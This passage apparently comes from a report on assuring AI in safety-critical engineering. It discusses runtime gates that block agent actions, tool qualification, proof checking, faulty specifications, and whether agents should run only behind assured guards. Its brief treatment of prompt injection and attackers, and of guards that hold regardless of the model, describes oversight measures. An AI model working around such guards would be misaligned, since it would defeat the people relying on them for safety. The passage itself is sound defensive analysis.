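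A gate, which is a conventional program that checks each action before it happens, can do much better. The agent wrongly restored a line in 30 runs, and a gate that enforced the contract rule would have blocked all 30. If every action has to pass through the gate, the rule holds for any model and any prompt, including a malicious one. But the gate relies on the company's records, so it would fail if a contract date were wrong. It also cannot make an agent do something it has omitted, such as testing the line after a repair.

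The same idea would stop some of the attacks on medical advice. A program could compare each recommended drug with a list of drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy and block thalidomide without understanding the conversation. The model might describe the drug in words that aren't on the list, but the designers could prevent this by letting it prescribe only from a fixed catalogue. The program would still allow a permitted drug that was wrong for the patient.

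### Engineering help

A tool can put a fault into a critical system without being part of it. For example, a compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a faulty one could introduce an error into a brake controller whose source code is correct. Aviation therefore uses tool qualification, set out in the standard DO-330, in which developers produce evidence about the tool itself. The evidence required depends on how much damage the tool's errors could do.

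A language model would be very hard to qualify, but it may not need to be. EASA holds that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without this check, the tool must be qualified to a level that matches the risk. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) similarly argues that critical industries already let engineers use tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the results.

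Much depends on what "fully" and "independently" mean. If a model writes the brake controller, engineers can review and test the code against its requirements as they would a colleague's. If it writes a list of hazards, checking every item will not reveal one that is missing, so engineers would have to do their own hazard analysis first and compare the two. A second model is not necessarily an independent reviewer either. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were strongly related, especially among the larger and more accurate ones, even when they came from different suppliers.

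Machine-checked proof is the strongest independent check. The model writes the program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, and a much simpler program checks every step of the proof. A sound checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter how the model found the proof or how often it failed beforehand. Engineers have to trust the checker, the specification and the translation into machine code, but not the model.

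The specification can still be wrong. The brake controller described earlier follows this rule, where *d* is the distance in metres and *v* the closing speed in metres a second:

brake if *d* / *v* < 1.5

Suppose the car is creeping forward at 1 metre a second, 10 metres behind someone walking away at 2 metres a second. The closing speed is −1, so *d* / *v* is −10, which is less than 1.5, and the car brakes hard for a person it could never hit. A program that does this meets the specification, and a proof checker would rightly accept it. The engineers should have written

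brake if *v* > 0 and *d* < 1.5*v*

Tan distinguishes a sound checker from a faithful specification, and points out that approving a specification does not prove that it captures what people wanted. If a model also writes the specification, that is the part people most need to examine.

Tan tried this approach on a segment of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. He divided the work into 17 parts and decided in advance where AI could be used and how to check its output. A model wrote the program that generates the spar's geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Conventional software then calculated the stresses. These looked acceptable, but the evidence that the calculation was detailed enough did not meet the limit set beforehand, so the question went to an engineer instead of counting as a pass. One small example run by the method's own author is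 weak evidence that the method would work across a whole aircraft programme, but it shows how critical work can use an AI tool's output without relying on trust in the tool.

### Only behind a guard?

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that evaluation alone can never be enough for models that act directly, because nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance. It cites a benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60 per cent for safety. Engineers who accept this argument would allow such a model only behind an assured guard.

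Developers would need to show that the guard can detect every serious danger without relying on the model, that it very probably has no faults, and that an attacker cannot reach its inputs. During a successful attack the model fails every time, so by Littlewood and Rushby's bound the guard has to meet the whole safety target alone. The system also needs a safe fallback. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, notes that stopping can itself be dangerous, for instance when a robot is balancing or holding a load.

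The opposing argument is that refusing a competent model also causes harm. Suppose a telephone service that takes a million calls a year misses 5 emergencies in every 1,000 calls, and a language model would miss 3. Rejecting the model would then mean 2,000 more missed emergencies a year. No simple guard can recognise a missed emergency, so requiring one would amount to banning the model. Models have also improved quickly, so results on old ones may understate what current ones can do.

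Supporters of this view would have to show that patients do better, not just that the model scores well on written cases. A randomised trial would need about 16,000 calls in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5 and 3 per 1,000. The supplier would have to keep the model unchanged throughout, or the result would apply to a mixture of versions. The trial would also need enough callers who are elderly, frightened or not fluent in the language to show whether they benefit too.

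Even a successful trial would provide little evidence about prompt injection, since few callers would be attackers. The service would need separate tests by people trying to break the system, and a limit on the harm a successful attack could do. It could prevent much of that harm by letting the model send an ambulance but never cancel one. A conventional program can enforce this rule without understanding the call.
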